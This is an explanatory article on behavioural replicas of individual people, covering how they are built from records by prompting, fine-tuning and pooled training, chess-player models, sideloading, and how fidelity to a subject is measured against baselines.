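# Digital replicas learned from a person's behaviour, and what they reveal about that person

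## What a behavioural replica is

A behavioural replica is a computer model built from a record of what one real person has said, chosen or done, and meant to respond to new inputs as that person would. Researchers have built these models from interviews, surveys and private messages, and businesses began using them around 2024.

Jeremy Allaire, the chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, has a behavioural replica of himself. *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (Sarah Kessler, The Straits Times, 2026) describes how he built it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by giving an AI agent his podcast interviews and public writing, along with internal communications. He called it the "Jeremy Allaire skill" and at first used it to help with drafts. He then opened it to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, who can now try ideas on it before bringing them to him.

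According to Kessler, the bot persuaded Allaire because it captured the way he thinks and writes so well. That is fairly weak evidence that the bot is suited to the job it now does. A draft can sound right to Allaire even if the bot answers an employee's question differently than he would have, and nobody in the article compares the bot's answers with his.

### Subject, record and policy

A replica's subject is the person it imitates, and its record is the data about that person used to make it. The record contains the subject's outputs (things they said or did) and, if available, the inputs they were responding to.

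Records of a person's behaviour vary in how much they show of what the person was responding to. In *Replacing Casey with Claude*, a journalist at the technology newsletter Platformer sets out to build a bot of a colleague, Casey Newton. The journalist downloaded nearly six years of the newsletter's posts, every edit Newton had made to the journalist's own articles, and nearly a year of the team's private chats. The edits are the clearest part of this record, because each one pairs an input (a draft) with an output (Newton's change to it). The published columns are outputs with most of their inputs missing, such as the news, conversations and discarded ideas that prompted them.

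A replica should copy the subject's policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each input and history. It is written $\pi(a \mid x, h)$, where $a$ is an action such as a reply, an edit or a vote, $x$ is the input, and $h$ is whatever has gone before. The rule uses probabilities because people do not always respond to the same thing in the same way. Allaire has a policy in this sense, even if he follows no rule consciously, because he is more likely to say some things than others when asked a given question after a given conversation.

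*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI copies of people, gives nearly the same expression, P(response | history, context), for what a copy should preserve over the long run. Brunet stresses the dependence on history and context. Two people can have the same overall frequencies of behaviour and still respond differently to the same situations. Suppose two managers each approve half of the spending requests they receive, but one approves the small requests and the other approves those from teams that met their targets. A program that approves requests by coin toss would match both managers' approval rates without being a replica of either manager.

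### How a language model comes to imitate one person

Most recent replicas run on a language model, a neural network that engineers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text so far. To write, the system draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

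$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid \text{text}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid \text{text}, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

A language model is already a policy, with texts as its inputs and texts as its actions. It isn't the policy of anyone in particular, so the builder must adapt it to one person's behaviour.

One way to do that is through the prompt, the text the model receives before it begins to write. A builder can put the record there, followed by a new question and an instruction to answer as the subject would. This doesn't change the network's parameters, the numbers fixed in training. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known cases. Joon Sung Park and colleagues used the transcript of a two-hour interview with the subject, and Olivier Toubia and colleagues used the raw text of the subject's answers to a 500-question survey. An interview of that length comes to about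 6,500 words, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of replicas made from survey data.

A decade of messages may be too long for a prompt, so builders often use retrieval. A search program finds the passages relevant to the current question and gives the model only those. Wellyanto and colleagues combined retrieval with a written prompt to imitate a member of their team, using ten years of personal messages.

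The other main way is fine-tuning, which changes the network's parameters by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. After fine-tuning on a subject's messages, the model is more likely to produce the sort of thing the subject writes, even when the prompt contains no sample of the subject's writing.

With either method, the record is the only source of information about the subject, but the network has also learned from the writing of a great many other people. Where the record lacks the relevant information, the answer comes from what people in general, or people who resemble the subject on paper, tend to say. *Synthetic Personalities* notes that no set of inputs captures a person fully, so every such model is a lossy representation. In the extreme case, the answers reflect nothing specific to the individual. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), a paper on the ethics of modelling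 particular minds, uses the term "proxy model" for a system that makes up for missing data about one patient, Diego, by substituting "patients like Diego". Such a model might predict Diego quite well, but that would mostly be evidence that Diego is typical.

The vocabulary in this field is unsettled. "Digital twin" comes from engineering, where it means a model of a physical object such as a machine. "Clone" and "double" are common in the press. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) traces several academic terms, including the "mimetic model" of Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues. A mimetic model is an algorithm trained on one person's behavioural data to simulate that person's future actions within a bounded domain. Because the domain is bounded, a replica may be good at one of its subject's activities and useless at the rest. That may be enough for a builder who only wants a stand-in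 for an editor.

### Emulations, likenesses and human-like chatbots

Mind uploading, which people often associate with such a model, would in its usual sense require a structural emulation, a model that copies the inner parts of a brain and their connections. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides the work into recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and then running the emulation with some form of body. The map must show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, and may also have to include the molecules that determine each synapse's strength. Non-invasive methods such as fMRI and EEG cannot provide this detail because they cannot resolve individual neurons. Emulating a human brain remains almost entirely theoretical.

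Allaire's bot required no measurement of his brain. The two kinds of model run in opposite directions: an emulation would start from the parts and, if it worked, yield the behaviour, whereas a replica starts from the behaviour and has whatever parts its builder found convenient. The parts of the Allaire skill are those of Claude, and they would be the same if the subject were somebody else. (Some enthusiasts call the behavioural route "sideloading", to mark the contrast with uploading.)

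A likeness of somebody's face or voice is different from a behavioural replica. Kessler reports that Sean Greenhalgh, who manages digital content at the storage company Wasabi, made a video avatar of the firm's head of sales, a rather staid British executive, dressed as a cowboy on a horse. A marketing executive at the company later used an avatar of herself to address a sales team in Tokyo in Japanese. These videos reproduce how a person looks and sounds, but somebody else has to decide what the avatar says. They contain no information about how the head of sales would reply to a customer's complaint.

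Some products combine likeness with behavioural replication. Kessler telephoned Lennybot, the double of the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky, and asked for advice on an imaginary peanut brittle company. In a voice much like Rachitsky's, the bot asked who the customers were. When Kessler said children, it objected that the real target was their parents. The voice is a likeness, while the objection may be a replication of Rachitsky's behaviour, depending on whether he would have made it or whether any competent adviser would have.

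That last possibility points to the easiest mistake in judging a replica, which is to conclude that it resembles Rachitsky because it seems human. Language models are now very good at passing for human. Wellyanto and colleagues cite experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which people conversed by text and had to say who was human. They judged GPT-4.5, released by OpenAI in 2025, to be the human in 73% of games when its prompt told it to adopt a persona. The persona didn't belong to a real person, so the result doesn't show whether the model could pass for someone the judges knew.

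Brunet separates three criteria that the word "identity" conflates. Fidelity to a target person means that the system behaves like this person and not like somebody else. Judging it requires a reference, either the original or data about the original, and in its strongest form a judge who knows the target. General human-likeness means that people cannot tell the system from some human or other, and an invented character can have it. Individuality means that the system has a course of its own, with stakes, vulnerability and consequences that nobody can cancel for it. This criterion requires no reference, because it concerns whether the system is an individual at all.

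Brunet argues that the three are logically independent. A chatbot with a persona can be human-like without resembling anyone in particular. A model can match its target's answers to a questionnaire but show no individuality over time. An unmistakable individual could also resemble neither its target nor a typical human. Copying the traits that set Allaire apart from other executives counts as fidelity, although in ordinary speech those traits would be called individuality. In Brunet's sense, the Allaire skill could be faithful in every detail and still lack individuality if its owner can erase a conversation that went badly without harming the bot. Brunet conjectures that, under certain conditions, judges who could probe for long enough would eventually notice this lack in the bot's behaviour, but knew of no study that had followed a copy over weeks or months.

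A behavioural replica is meant to reproduce a particular person's behaviour faithfully. It may need to be somewhat human-like to do this, at least when that behaviour is conversation. An assistant that learns its owner's preferences has a different purpose, and Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish tools customised for you from agents that replicate you. An assistant can book the flights Allaire likes without sounding anything like him.

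### From questionnaires to language models

The ambition to replicate a person predates the technology. In the mid-1990s the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge began to design web questionnaires with thousands of items to archive personalities. Bainbridge (2006) describes how he took 2,000 predictions from about 20,000 people's answers to an open question on what the world would be like in a century. A person recording their personality then rated how good it would be if each prediction came true, and how likely that was. Ten more modules of the same kind brought the total to 44,000 measurements, and another system added 80,000 by asking for ratings of 4,000 events on 20 emotions. Bainbridge advised starting with a low-fidelity record and improving it as technology allowed. He also warned against a "lowest common denominator fallacy", the habit of measuring what all humanity shares and so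 missing the individual. His book *Personality Capture and Emulation* (2013) continued this work.

Bainbridge had a very large record but no good way to infer from it an answer the subject had never given. Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur, named the missing software "mindware" before it existed. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Rothblatt described it as software that sets its own parameters to match those discernible from a "mindfile", a database of a person's thoughts, memories, feelings and opinions. The result would be a conscious "mindclone". Macmillan's description of Rothblatt's book *Virtually Human* presents an early attempt, Bina48, a talking robot that Hanson Robotics built on a mindfile from Rothblatt's wife.

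Language models do part of mindware's job by turning a person's record into answers to new questions, and nobody has to settle whether the result is conscious. When Park and colleagues reported their replicas of more than 1,000 interviewed people, Mindplex's *AI could already reproduce your personality and behavior* (2024) placed the work in the tradition of Bainbridge and Rothblatt, but doubted that questionnaires, emails and posts could ever hold enough detail to emulate a real personality.

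### Two questions about a replica

Rothblatt's mindclone combines two questions that should be kept separate, whether a replica responds as its subject would and what a good match shows about the subject's inner workings. Suppose a Circle employee asks the Allaire skill whether Allaire would back a certain partnership, and the bot replies that he would not, because the regulatory risk is too high. Somebody can check that answer by putting the same proposal to Allaire. But even if he also says no, and gives the same reason in the same words, it does not follow that he refused because of regulatory risk. He might distrust the partner and prefer not to say so.

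Brunet's notation helps to show where the gap lies. At each moment $t$ a person has an internal state $\sigma_t$ and faces a context $c_t$, and the output $o_t$ depends on both:

$$o_t \sim P(\cdot \mid \sigma_t, c_t), \qquad \sigma_{t+1} \sim K(\cdot \mid \sigma_t, c_t, x_t)$$

The right-hand formula describes how events $x_t$ change the person's state from one moment to the next. A record contains outputs, some of the context and perhaps a few of the events, but not $\sigma$. A replica also has internal states, but they are a language model's, and neither prompting nor fine-tuning on the record compares them with the subject's.

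This hardly matters for the question of matching responses, and Brunet deliberately keeps to that question. Brunet takes no position on whether inner structure exists, but holds that anyone who posits a hidden difference between two systems must give a causal account of how it would show. *Cognitive Digital Twins* defines its object more ambitiously, as a representation of a specific person's "cognitive states, dispositions, or processes". A model must be right about more than outputs to meet that definition, though the paper insists that the result is still "a representation of a person, not the person".

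The two questions are related. An employee who wants to know what Allaire's refusal depends on could describe the same partnership to the bot with the regulatory problem solved and see whether the answer changes. If Allaire's own answer would change in the same way, the replica has captured something about the basis for his refusal just by getting more responses right. It is harder to establish how much of a subject's goals and beliefs can be captured this way, and whether any part would remain out of reach, than to tell whether the bot sounds like its owner.

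## How a replica is learned from a record of actions

The most direct way to turn a record into a replica is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to assign high probability to the actions the subject took. It needs a record made of pairs, each consisting of a situation $x$ and the subject's action $a$ in that situation. For a chess player, $x$ is a position and $a$ is a move. For somebody answering messages, $x$ is the conversation so far and $a$ is the reply. (Here $x$ includes the history $h$, which keeps the notation short.)

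### The cloning objective

The builder begins with a network that computes $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$, a probability for every possible action in situation $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. For each pair in the record, the training program looks up the probability that the network gave to the subject's actual action and takes its negative logarithm. The sum of these numbers is the loss:

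$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)$$

An action adds nothing to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times.

Suppose colleagues invite the subject to lunch on four similar days, and the subject says yes on three of them. If the network gives "yes" a probability of $p$, the loss is $-3\log p - \log(1-p)$. This is 3.26 at $p = 0.4$ and reaches its minimum, 2.25, at $p = 0.75$. Always guessing "yes" would be right on three of the four days, and no other fixed guess does better, but the loss at $p = 1$ is infinite because the network gives the refusal zero probability.

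*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) spells out what the training program is minimising, on average, when it lowers this loss. Write $\pi_S$ for the subject's real policy and $d_S$ for the distribution of situations the subject meets. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_S}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_S,\; a \sim \pi_S}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\big] + C$$

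The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when they are the same. $C$ depends on how variable the subject is, and training can't change it. The subject's own policy therefore gets the best possible score. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats the same procedure as maximum likelihood estimation, so the estimate converges on the demonstrator's behaviour as the record grows, provided the network can represent that behaviour.

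The average over $d_S$ covers only situations that the subject meets. If nobody in the record offers the subject a bribe, the network can respond to a bribe in any way without raising its loss. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) makes the same point about unvisited states and connects it to errors that build up over a sequence of actions.

The loss also weights every pair equally, so a poor prediction about a resignation letter adds no more to the loss than an equally poor one about a greeting. In a language model the pairs are tokens, and most tokens in a message are ones almost anybody would have written at that point. A model can greatly reduce its loss by learning the subject's punctuation and favourite phrases while still getting their opinions wrong.

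The loss also does not depend on whether an action was wise or why the subject took it. A replica of a mediocre chess player should blunder where the player blunders. Textbooks often assume that the demonstrator is good at the task, which makes sense for training a robot. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), for example, assumes in its account of cloning that the expert acts optimally.

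### The pull towards the average

Four lunches are weak evidence. A probability of 75% fits them best, but someone who accepts half of all invitations would still have a 25% chance of accepting exactly three out of four. With only one lunch on record, the loss would be lowest at 0% or 100%, and neither is a plausible estimate.

A sensible estimate starts from what people in general do. Suppose that people accept 40% of such invitations, and that the builder lets this count as 10 earlier answers, 4 of them yes and 6 no. Adding the subject's own answers gives

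$$\frac{3 + 4}{4 + 10} = 50\%$$

More generally, if the subject said yes $k$ times out of $n$, and a population rate of $q$ counts as $m$ answers, the estimate is $(k + mq)/(n + m)$. The population rate has a weight of $m/(n+m)$, or 71% here. With 30 acceptances out of 40, the estimate would rise to 68%, and with 300 out of 400, to 74%.

If the builder chooses $m$ to reflect how much people really differ, the adjusted estimates will be closer to the truth than the raw ones, on average across many subjects. But this pull makes replicas of unusual people less accurate. For example, a subject who really does accept 75% of invitations gets a replica that refuses twice as many lunches as the subject would.

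A neural network starts with parameters that already encode other people's behaviour, and a short record changes them only a little. The strength of the pull toward that behaviour depends on which parameters the builder allows to change and for how long, rather than on a chosen number such as 10. The chess results below show that the pull can be too weak or too strong.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and pooled training

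Builders can put the record in a model's prompt, fine-tune a model on it, or train one model on many people's records with a small set of parameters reserved for each person. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged, so it doesn't minimise the cloning loss on the subject's record. It relies on the network to infer from the text what sort of person is speaking.

Retrieval from a long record needs no training, though *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) notes that delay and prompt length still limit it. More text isn't always better. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers asked a model to imitate authors from up to 20 excerpts each, and performance peaked at five.

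Descriptions of a person seem to help even less. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants. They put facts about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, before the transcript and checked whether language models then gave a higher probability to that participant's choices. The effect was practically zero, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. However, each transcript covers a whole session, so the participant's earlier choices may already have supplied most of what a description could add.

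Fine-tuning on one person's output can do much better, at least for prose style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and trained writers produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Readers with graduate training in creative writing then compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models were given a prompt with examples, the odds that readers chose the AI passage as closer to the author's style were 0.16 to 1. When the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors, the odds were 8.16 to 1. The median cost was $81 per author.

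Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the passages with other people's imitations of the author, so the result doesn't show that the passages matched what the author would have written. It's also unclear how much of the gain came from learning to write like the author. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the researchers found that fine-tuning had removed clichés typical of AI prose. The improvement didn't correlate with how much of the author's text was used for training. We would expect this if much of the benefit came from suppressing the chatbot's usual style, which training on any author's books might do.

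Pooled training uses far more data, but it doesn't produce a replica by itself. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a project that fine-tuned a model on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people. The project mainly tested whether the model matched the spread of answers in each experimental condition, which a model can do without telling any two participants apart. Fine-tuning may also have side effects. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 became worse at following instructions after being fine-tuned on a survey of about 2,000 people.

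To get individuals out of pooled training, the builder splits the parameters into a shared part $\phi$ and a short list of numbers $e_i$ for each person $i$, and minimises the loss over everybody:

$$L(\phi, e_1, \dots, e_N) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{(x,a) \in D_i} \log \pi(a \mid x;\, \phi, e_i)$$

where $D_i$ is person $i$'s record. For a newcomer, the builder can leave $\phi$ alone and fit only a new $e$. Most of what the model needs to know about the activity then comes from other people, and the newcomer's record only has to show how this person differs from them.

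### Chess players

Chess comes closest to a pure case of learning from actions, because the records on online platforms contain every position and move but nothing that the players have written about themselves. Most of this work starts from Maia, a family of nine networks that predict the moves of human players at different strengths, whereas ordinary chess programs look for the best move.

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned Maia separately on the games of each of 400 players. Outside the opening, the personal models predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best general Maia. The gain depended heavily on the number of games in the record. For players with 40,000 games, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.0%. With 5,000 games it rose from 53.2% to 55.0%, and with 1,000 games it fell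 from 52.7% to 49.7%. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the network learned accidents of those particular games. In terms of the lunch example, it gave too little weight to the population.

The personal models could also identify players from their games. The researchers ran every model on 100 games by one of the 400 players and picked the one that predicted the most moves. That model belonged to the right player 98% of the time, and 99% of the time when they used only the player's blunders, so the models had learned how each player tends to go wrong.

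This is less impressive as evidence of close copying than it sounds. A hundred games contain roughly 4,000 of the player's moves. If the right model is 5 points more accurate than a wrong one, it will predict about 200 more of them, while chance variation in such a count is only around 30. A slight resemblance is enough to identify somebody when there are thousands of moves to compare, and the same model still gets more than 40% of individual moves wrong. (Some of those misses are unavoidable, since players don't always repeat themselves in the same position.)

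Later work pooled the players. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, trained one model on 47,864 people. It has a shared stock of adapters, which are small matrices added to the weights of a frozen network, and each player has a "style vector" of 256 numbers that determines how to mix them. In the simplest version, player $i$'s weights are

$$W_i = W_0 + A_i B_i^{\top}, \qquad A_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} A^{(j)}, \qquad B_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} B^{(j)}$$

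where $W_0$ is frozen, the matrices $A^{(j)}$ and $B^{(j)}$ belong to everybody, and only the mixing weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are personal. Average accuracy was 59.0%, against 54.4% for the base model. This came within a point of separately fine-tuned models for about 1% of the computing cost per player. Omi and colleagues also split single players' games into separate batches and fitted a vector to each. Vectors from the same player were much more alike than vectors from different players, which is decent evidence that the numbers describe something stable about the person.

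Pooling also reduces how much data each person has to supply. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2% with only 20 games per player. They first trained the shared network on "prototype" players with long records. For a newcomer, a second network finds the prototypes whose play is most similar, and the newcomer's personal numbers start from a weighted average of theirs. Starting from players of equal strength instead gave 52.5%. So the replica is still pulled towards other people, but this does less harm when those people play like the subject.

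Tang and colleagues also varied how much of the network could change. With 20 games, freezing the shared part worked better (53.2% against 53.0%), but with about 500 games, letting the whole network change worked slightly better (54.0% against 53.7%). This is the same trade-off as in the lunch example, where the 10 earlier answers correspond to the frozen parameters.

The approach has had less success with the very best players. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted personal numbers for 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Fischer and Kasparov, but accuracy rose by only half a percentage point on average. It fell slightly for Capablanca, Korchnoi and Larsen. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had also failed to get their usual gains with grandmasters. They conjectured that when players usually find a near-optimal move,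 it is hard to predict their moves better than an ordinary chess engine already does. Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue instead that counting exact matches does not capture style.

### Sideloading

Nobody has a record of a whole life that resembles a database of chess games, so Turchin and Sitelew (2024), in *Sideloading*, have the subject write much of the record. The term "sideloading" comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a dying man adjusts a model of himself until he can't tell its behaviour from his own.

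The method sorts information by how well it predicts everyday behaviour. Core facts, ideally several hundred, go into the prompt, where the model can consider all of them for every answer. Long-term memories go into a searchable file. Historical facts that the subject has mostly forgotten serve only as a source for extracting new material. The model also gets general instructions for using the files, along with chat logs as examples of style.

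Alexey Turchin, who was his own first subject, had about 300,000 tokens of facts and 800,000 tokens of memories, mostly from 15 years of diaries. He corrected the replica by hand, adding the right fact when it got one wrong and a rule or another sample of his writing when it sounded wrong. Turchin and Sitelew preferred prompting to fine-tuning because such changes are quick and cheap and the text stays readable.

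Turchin estimated that the replica got 70% of facts and 20% of what he called the "vibe" right, and that it produced almost no original insights. The faults he lists are more informative than these estimates, which are one man's judgements of his own replica, using 2024 models. The replica was cruder and more aggressive than he is, which *Sideloading* attributes to stereotypes about his age and nationality outweighing the facts he had supplied. This is again a pull towards the average, in this case the average of people of his age and nationality. At other times the replica slipped back into the manner of an AI assistant, or drew connections between parts of his life that he had never made.

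Turchin's corrections stand in for the cloning loss, but the loss compares the replica with what the subject did, whereas Turchin compared it with what he thought he would do. A person who overestimates his own patience could correct a replica until it was as patient as he imagines himself to be. *Sideloading* also mentions a risk in the other direction, that the subject begins to talk like the chatbot.

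A dead subject can't make corrections. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes a replica, built in early 2026, of a Moscow scientist and transhumanist who died in 2022. Its record has about 4,000 pages, including 2,000 pages of private messages and 1,300 pages of scientific papers, along with recollections from his mother. Because he never kept a diary, this replica draws on less self-description than Turchin's and more observed behaviour, plus a good deal of other people's recollections.

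According to a technical overview that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote for the post, each reply goes through 25 steps. Claude plans the answer, Google's Gemini drafts it with the record in its prompt, and Claude edits the draft. Claude working alone had produced text that lost Kiriluk's messiness. Other steps choose moods and bodily sensations by weighted random selection, and one recurring complaint can't come up again for 25 messages. That rule is meant to prevent repetition, not to match how often Kiriluk complained. In such cases the designers wrote part of the character themselves rather than learning it from the record, even if it fits him well.

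A close friend of Kiriluk's found the replica's style, slang and interests highly accurate. The builder reports that it often forgets things, keeps bringing up his unfinished doctorate and needs corrections every day. The replica also saves its own conversations as memories, so the share of its "past" that Kiriluk had no part in grows the longer it runs. After 22 days, the saved conversations came to 14,165 lines, compared with 43,253 in the original record.

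### Recording everything, or asking

Some people would solve the shortage of data by recording everything the subject sees and hears. One proposal is for 1,000 volunteers to wear cameras for 14 hours a day over five years, which would yield about 25 million hours of video for less than $2 million. A camera captures the subject's inputs as well as outputs, including the conversations that published writing leaves out. However, the video would not contain thoughts. Turchin and Sitelew add that many of the events that matter most happened long before the recording began.

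In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern Branwen also objects that daily life is repetitive. People spend little time in unusual situations, so after a while another week of recording adds hardly anything about their deeper preferences. This also follows from the cloning objective, since more footage from the same $d_S$ improves the replica mainly where it is already good.

Gwern's main target, though, is prompting a model whose parameters stay frozen. The mid-2026 essay argues that further training has given chatbots a fixed personality that a prompt can't remove, so much so that GPT-3 in 2020 seemed to grasp Gwern's writing better than GPT-5.5 Pro. It also argues that a prompt mostly helps a network find something it has already learned, so if it has learned nothing close to the subject, 100,000 tokens of examples won't make up for that. Retrieval misses whatever nobody thinks to search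 for, and the subject's corrections are lost when the session ends.

The claim about personality has independent support. Binz and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and the assistants were nearly always worse at predicting human choices. The gap was small but grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The results on literary style also favour fine-tuning over prompting. But in that study the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT, which was already an assistant, so the chatbot manner can't be as permanent as *Guardian Angels* sometimes implies. The essay also concedes that models often use a fact better when it is in the prompt than when they have only been fine-tuned on it. For now, it seems reasonable to use fine-tuning for style and put facts in the prompt.

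Gwern proposes instead to keep fine-tuning the model on everything the subject writes, and to have it ask the subject questions where its predictions are most uncertain. A first prototype, planned for summer 2026, would train on about a gigabyte of Gwern's own text, including more than a million chat messages. The questions should be an efficient way to cover situations that never come up in daily life. But as in replicas built from interviews, the answers are the subject's descriptions of themselves, and people may not do what they say they would in a strange hypothetical. Gwern proposes to score the prototype by its loss on recent comments kept out of the training data. This is an advantage over hand-corrected replicas, because it tests the prototype against things the subject really wrote.

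## How to measure whether a replica matches its subject

To test a replica, a researcher holds back some of the subject's answers, puts the same questions to the replica and compares the two. Most studies score each comparison by how close the answers are:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{replica's answer} - \text{subject's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

In an example from *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, the subject answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, the replica answers 6, and the accuracy is 0.833. On a yes-or-no question, accuracy is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

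### High scores without the subject

A model can score well on accuracy and correlation with no information about the subject. Suppose the item means, which are people's average answers to each question, are 80 and 20 for two questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The subject answers 90 and 10. A model that predicts 80 and 20 for everyone is off by 10 points on each question, so its accuracy is 90%. Its answers also correlate perfectly with the subject's across the two questions, because both are higher on the first than on the second. The model would get the same accuracy and correlation for someone who answers 70 and 30, although that person differs from the average in the opposite direction.

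These two people differ in how their answers deviate from the item means. The subject's deviations are +10 and −10, and the other person's are −10 and +10. The model in effect predicts a deviation of zero every time.

With only two questions, a correlation can only be 1 or −1. Correlations can also mislead when there are many questions. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared 1,567 people's answers with those of their replicas and found an average correlation across questions of 0.350. When they replaced each replica with the average answers of everybody else, the correlation rose to 0.415.

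### Three levels of fidelity

Ahn and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a set of replicas can match a set of people. Item-mean fidelity requires the replicas' average answer to each question to equal the people's average. Distributional fidelity also requires the replicas' answers to have the same spread and distribution shape around that average as the people's answers. Individual fidelity also requires each replica's answers to differ from the average in the same direction and by the same amount as its subject's answers.

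Here is a made-up example in which four people answer one question and three models try to predict them:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 | | |
| Everyone gets the mean | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 90% | none |
| Right answers, wrong people | 85 | 65 | 95 | 75 | 85% | 0 |
| Right order, 20 points too low | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 80% | 1 |

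Only the model with the lowest accuracy shows how Ana differs from Dev. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about experiments. Randomly reassigning a model's answers across people leaves the average effect of a treatment unchanged but removes all information about individuals. Predictions that share a bias can still put people in the right order. A few real answers are then enough to correct the bias, but no correction can add information about individuals that the predictions lack.

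Accuracy can't show whether replicas rank people correctly when all the answers are near the mean. *Synthetic Personalities* therefore also reports the correlation across people, computed separately for each question, and the ratio of the replicas' standard deviation to the people's. Correlation alone isn't enough either, because it would be perfect even if every replica answered 20 points lower than its subject.

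Not every use requires all three levels. A company that wants to know the average demand for a product needs only item-mean fidelity. The Circle employees who consult a replica of their chief executive need individual fidelity, because they could find out what a typical executive would say without the replica. Few studies test for individual fidelity. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on language models as substitutes for human respondents, including 52 empirical papers that favoured the practice. By their criteria, 35 of the 52 tested only averages and 11 tested distributions. The remaining six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, but none reported how well the item mean would have predicted those answers.

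### Comparing the replica with the subject's own second answer

People don't always give the same answer twice, so it would be unfair to expect 100% accuracy of a replica. Researchers therefore often put the same questions to the subjects again after some weeks. How well people reproduce their earlier answers is their test-retest consistency, and dividing the replica's accuracy by it gives the normalised accuracy:

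$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{replica}}}{A_{\text{retest}}}$$

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 Americans and later repeated 88 of the questions. People reproduced their own answers with 81.72% accuracy, and their replicas reached 71.72%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a normalised accuracy of about 88%.

That sounds close to the best one could hope for. But random guessing had an accuracy of 59.17% on the same questions, so its normalised accuracy is 72%. The measure has a high floor, and one can't tell from it how much of the 88% required any knowledge of the person. A better question is how far the replica gets from an uninformed baseline towards the subject's own consistency:

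$$\text{score above baseline} = \frac{A_{\text{replica}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}{A_{\text{retest}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The replicas score 56% with random guessing as the baseline. That baseline is very weak, and the obvious alternative is to predict the average or most common answer for everyone.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the figures for such a comparison. Park, Zou and colleagues have since rerun their replicas of 1,052 Americans with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. On a standard social survey, always choosing the sample's most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time. The table shows their results beside those of the Twin-2K-500 replicas. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the scoring for the Twin-2K-500 replicas and added an item-mean baseline.

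| Replicas | Accuracy | Baseline | Retest | Normalised accuracy | Score above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, from demographics | 60.4% | 59.3% | 79.5% | 76% | 5% |
| Park and colleagues, from interviews and surveys | 72.8% | 59.3% | 79.5% | 92% | 67% |
| Twin-2K-500, from surveys | 72.65% | 75.56% | 81.63% | 89% | −48% |

The replicas in the last two rows have about the same normalised accuracy, but when scored above baseline, one set gets two thirds of the way to human consistency and the other does worse than a model that ignores the person. The demographic replicas, despite their 76%, hardly improve on giving everyone the same answer.

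The score above baseline has weaknesses too. It depends on the choice of baseline, and nearly the same replicas scored 56% with one baseline and −48% with another. It also becomes unstable when the baseline is close to the retest, as in the Twin-2K-500 data, where they are only six points apart. And because it still uses accuracy, it favours answers near the average. The replicas that scored −48% do contain some information about their subjects, as we'll see.

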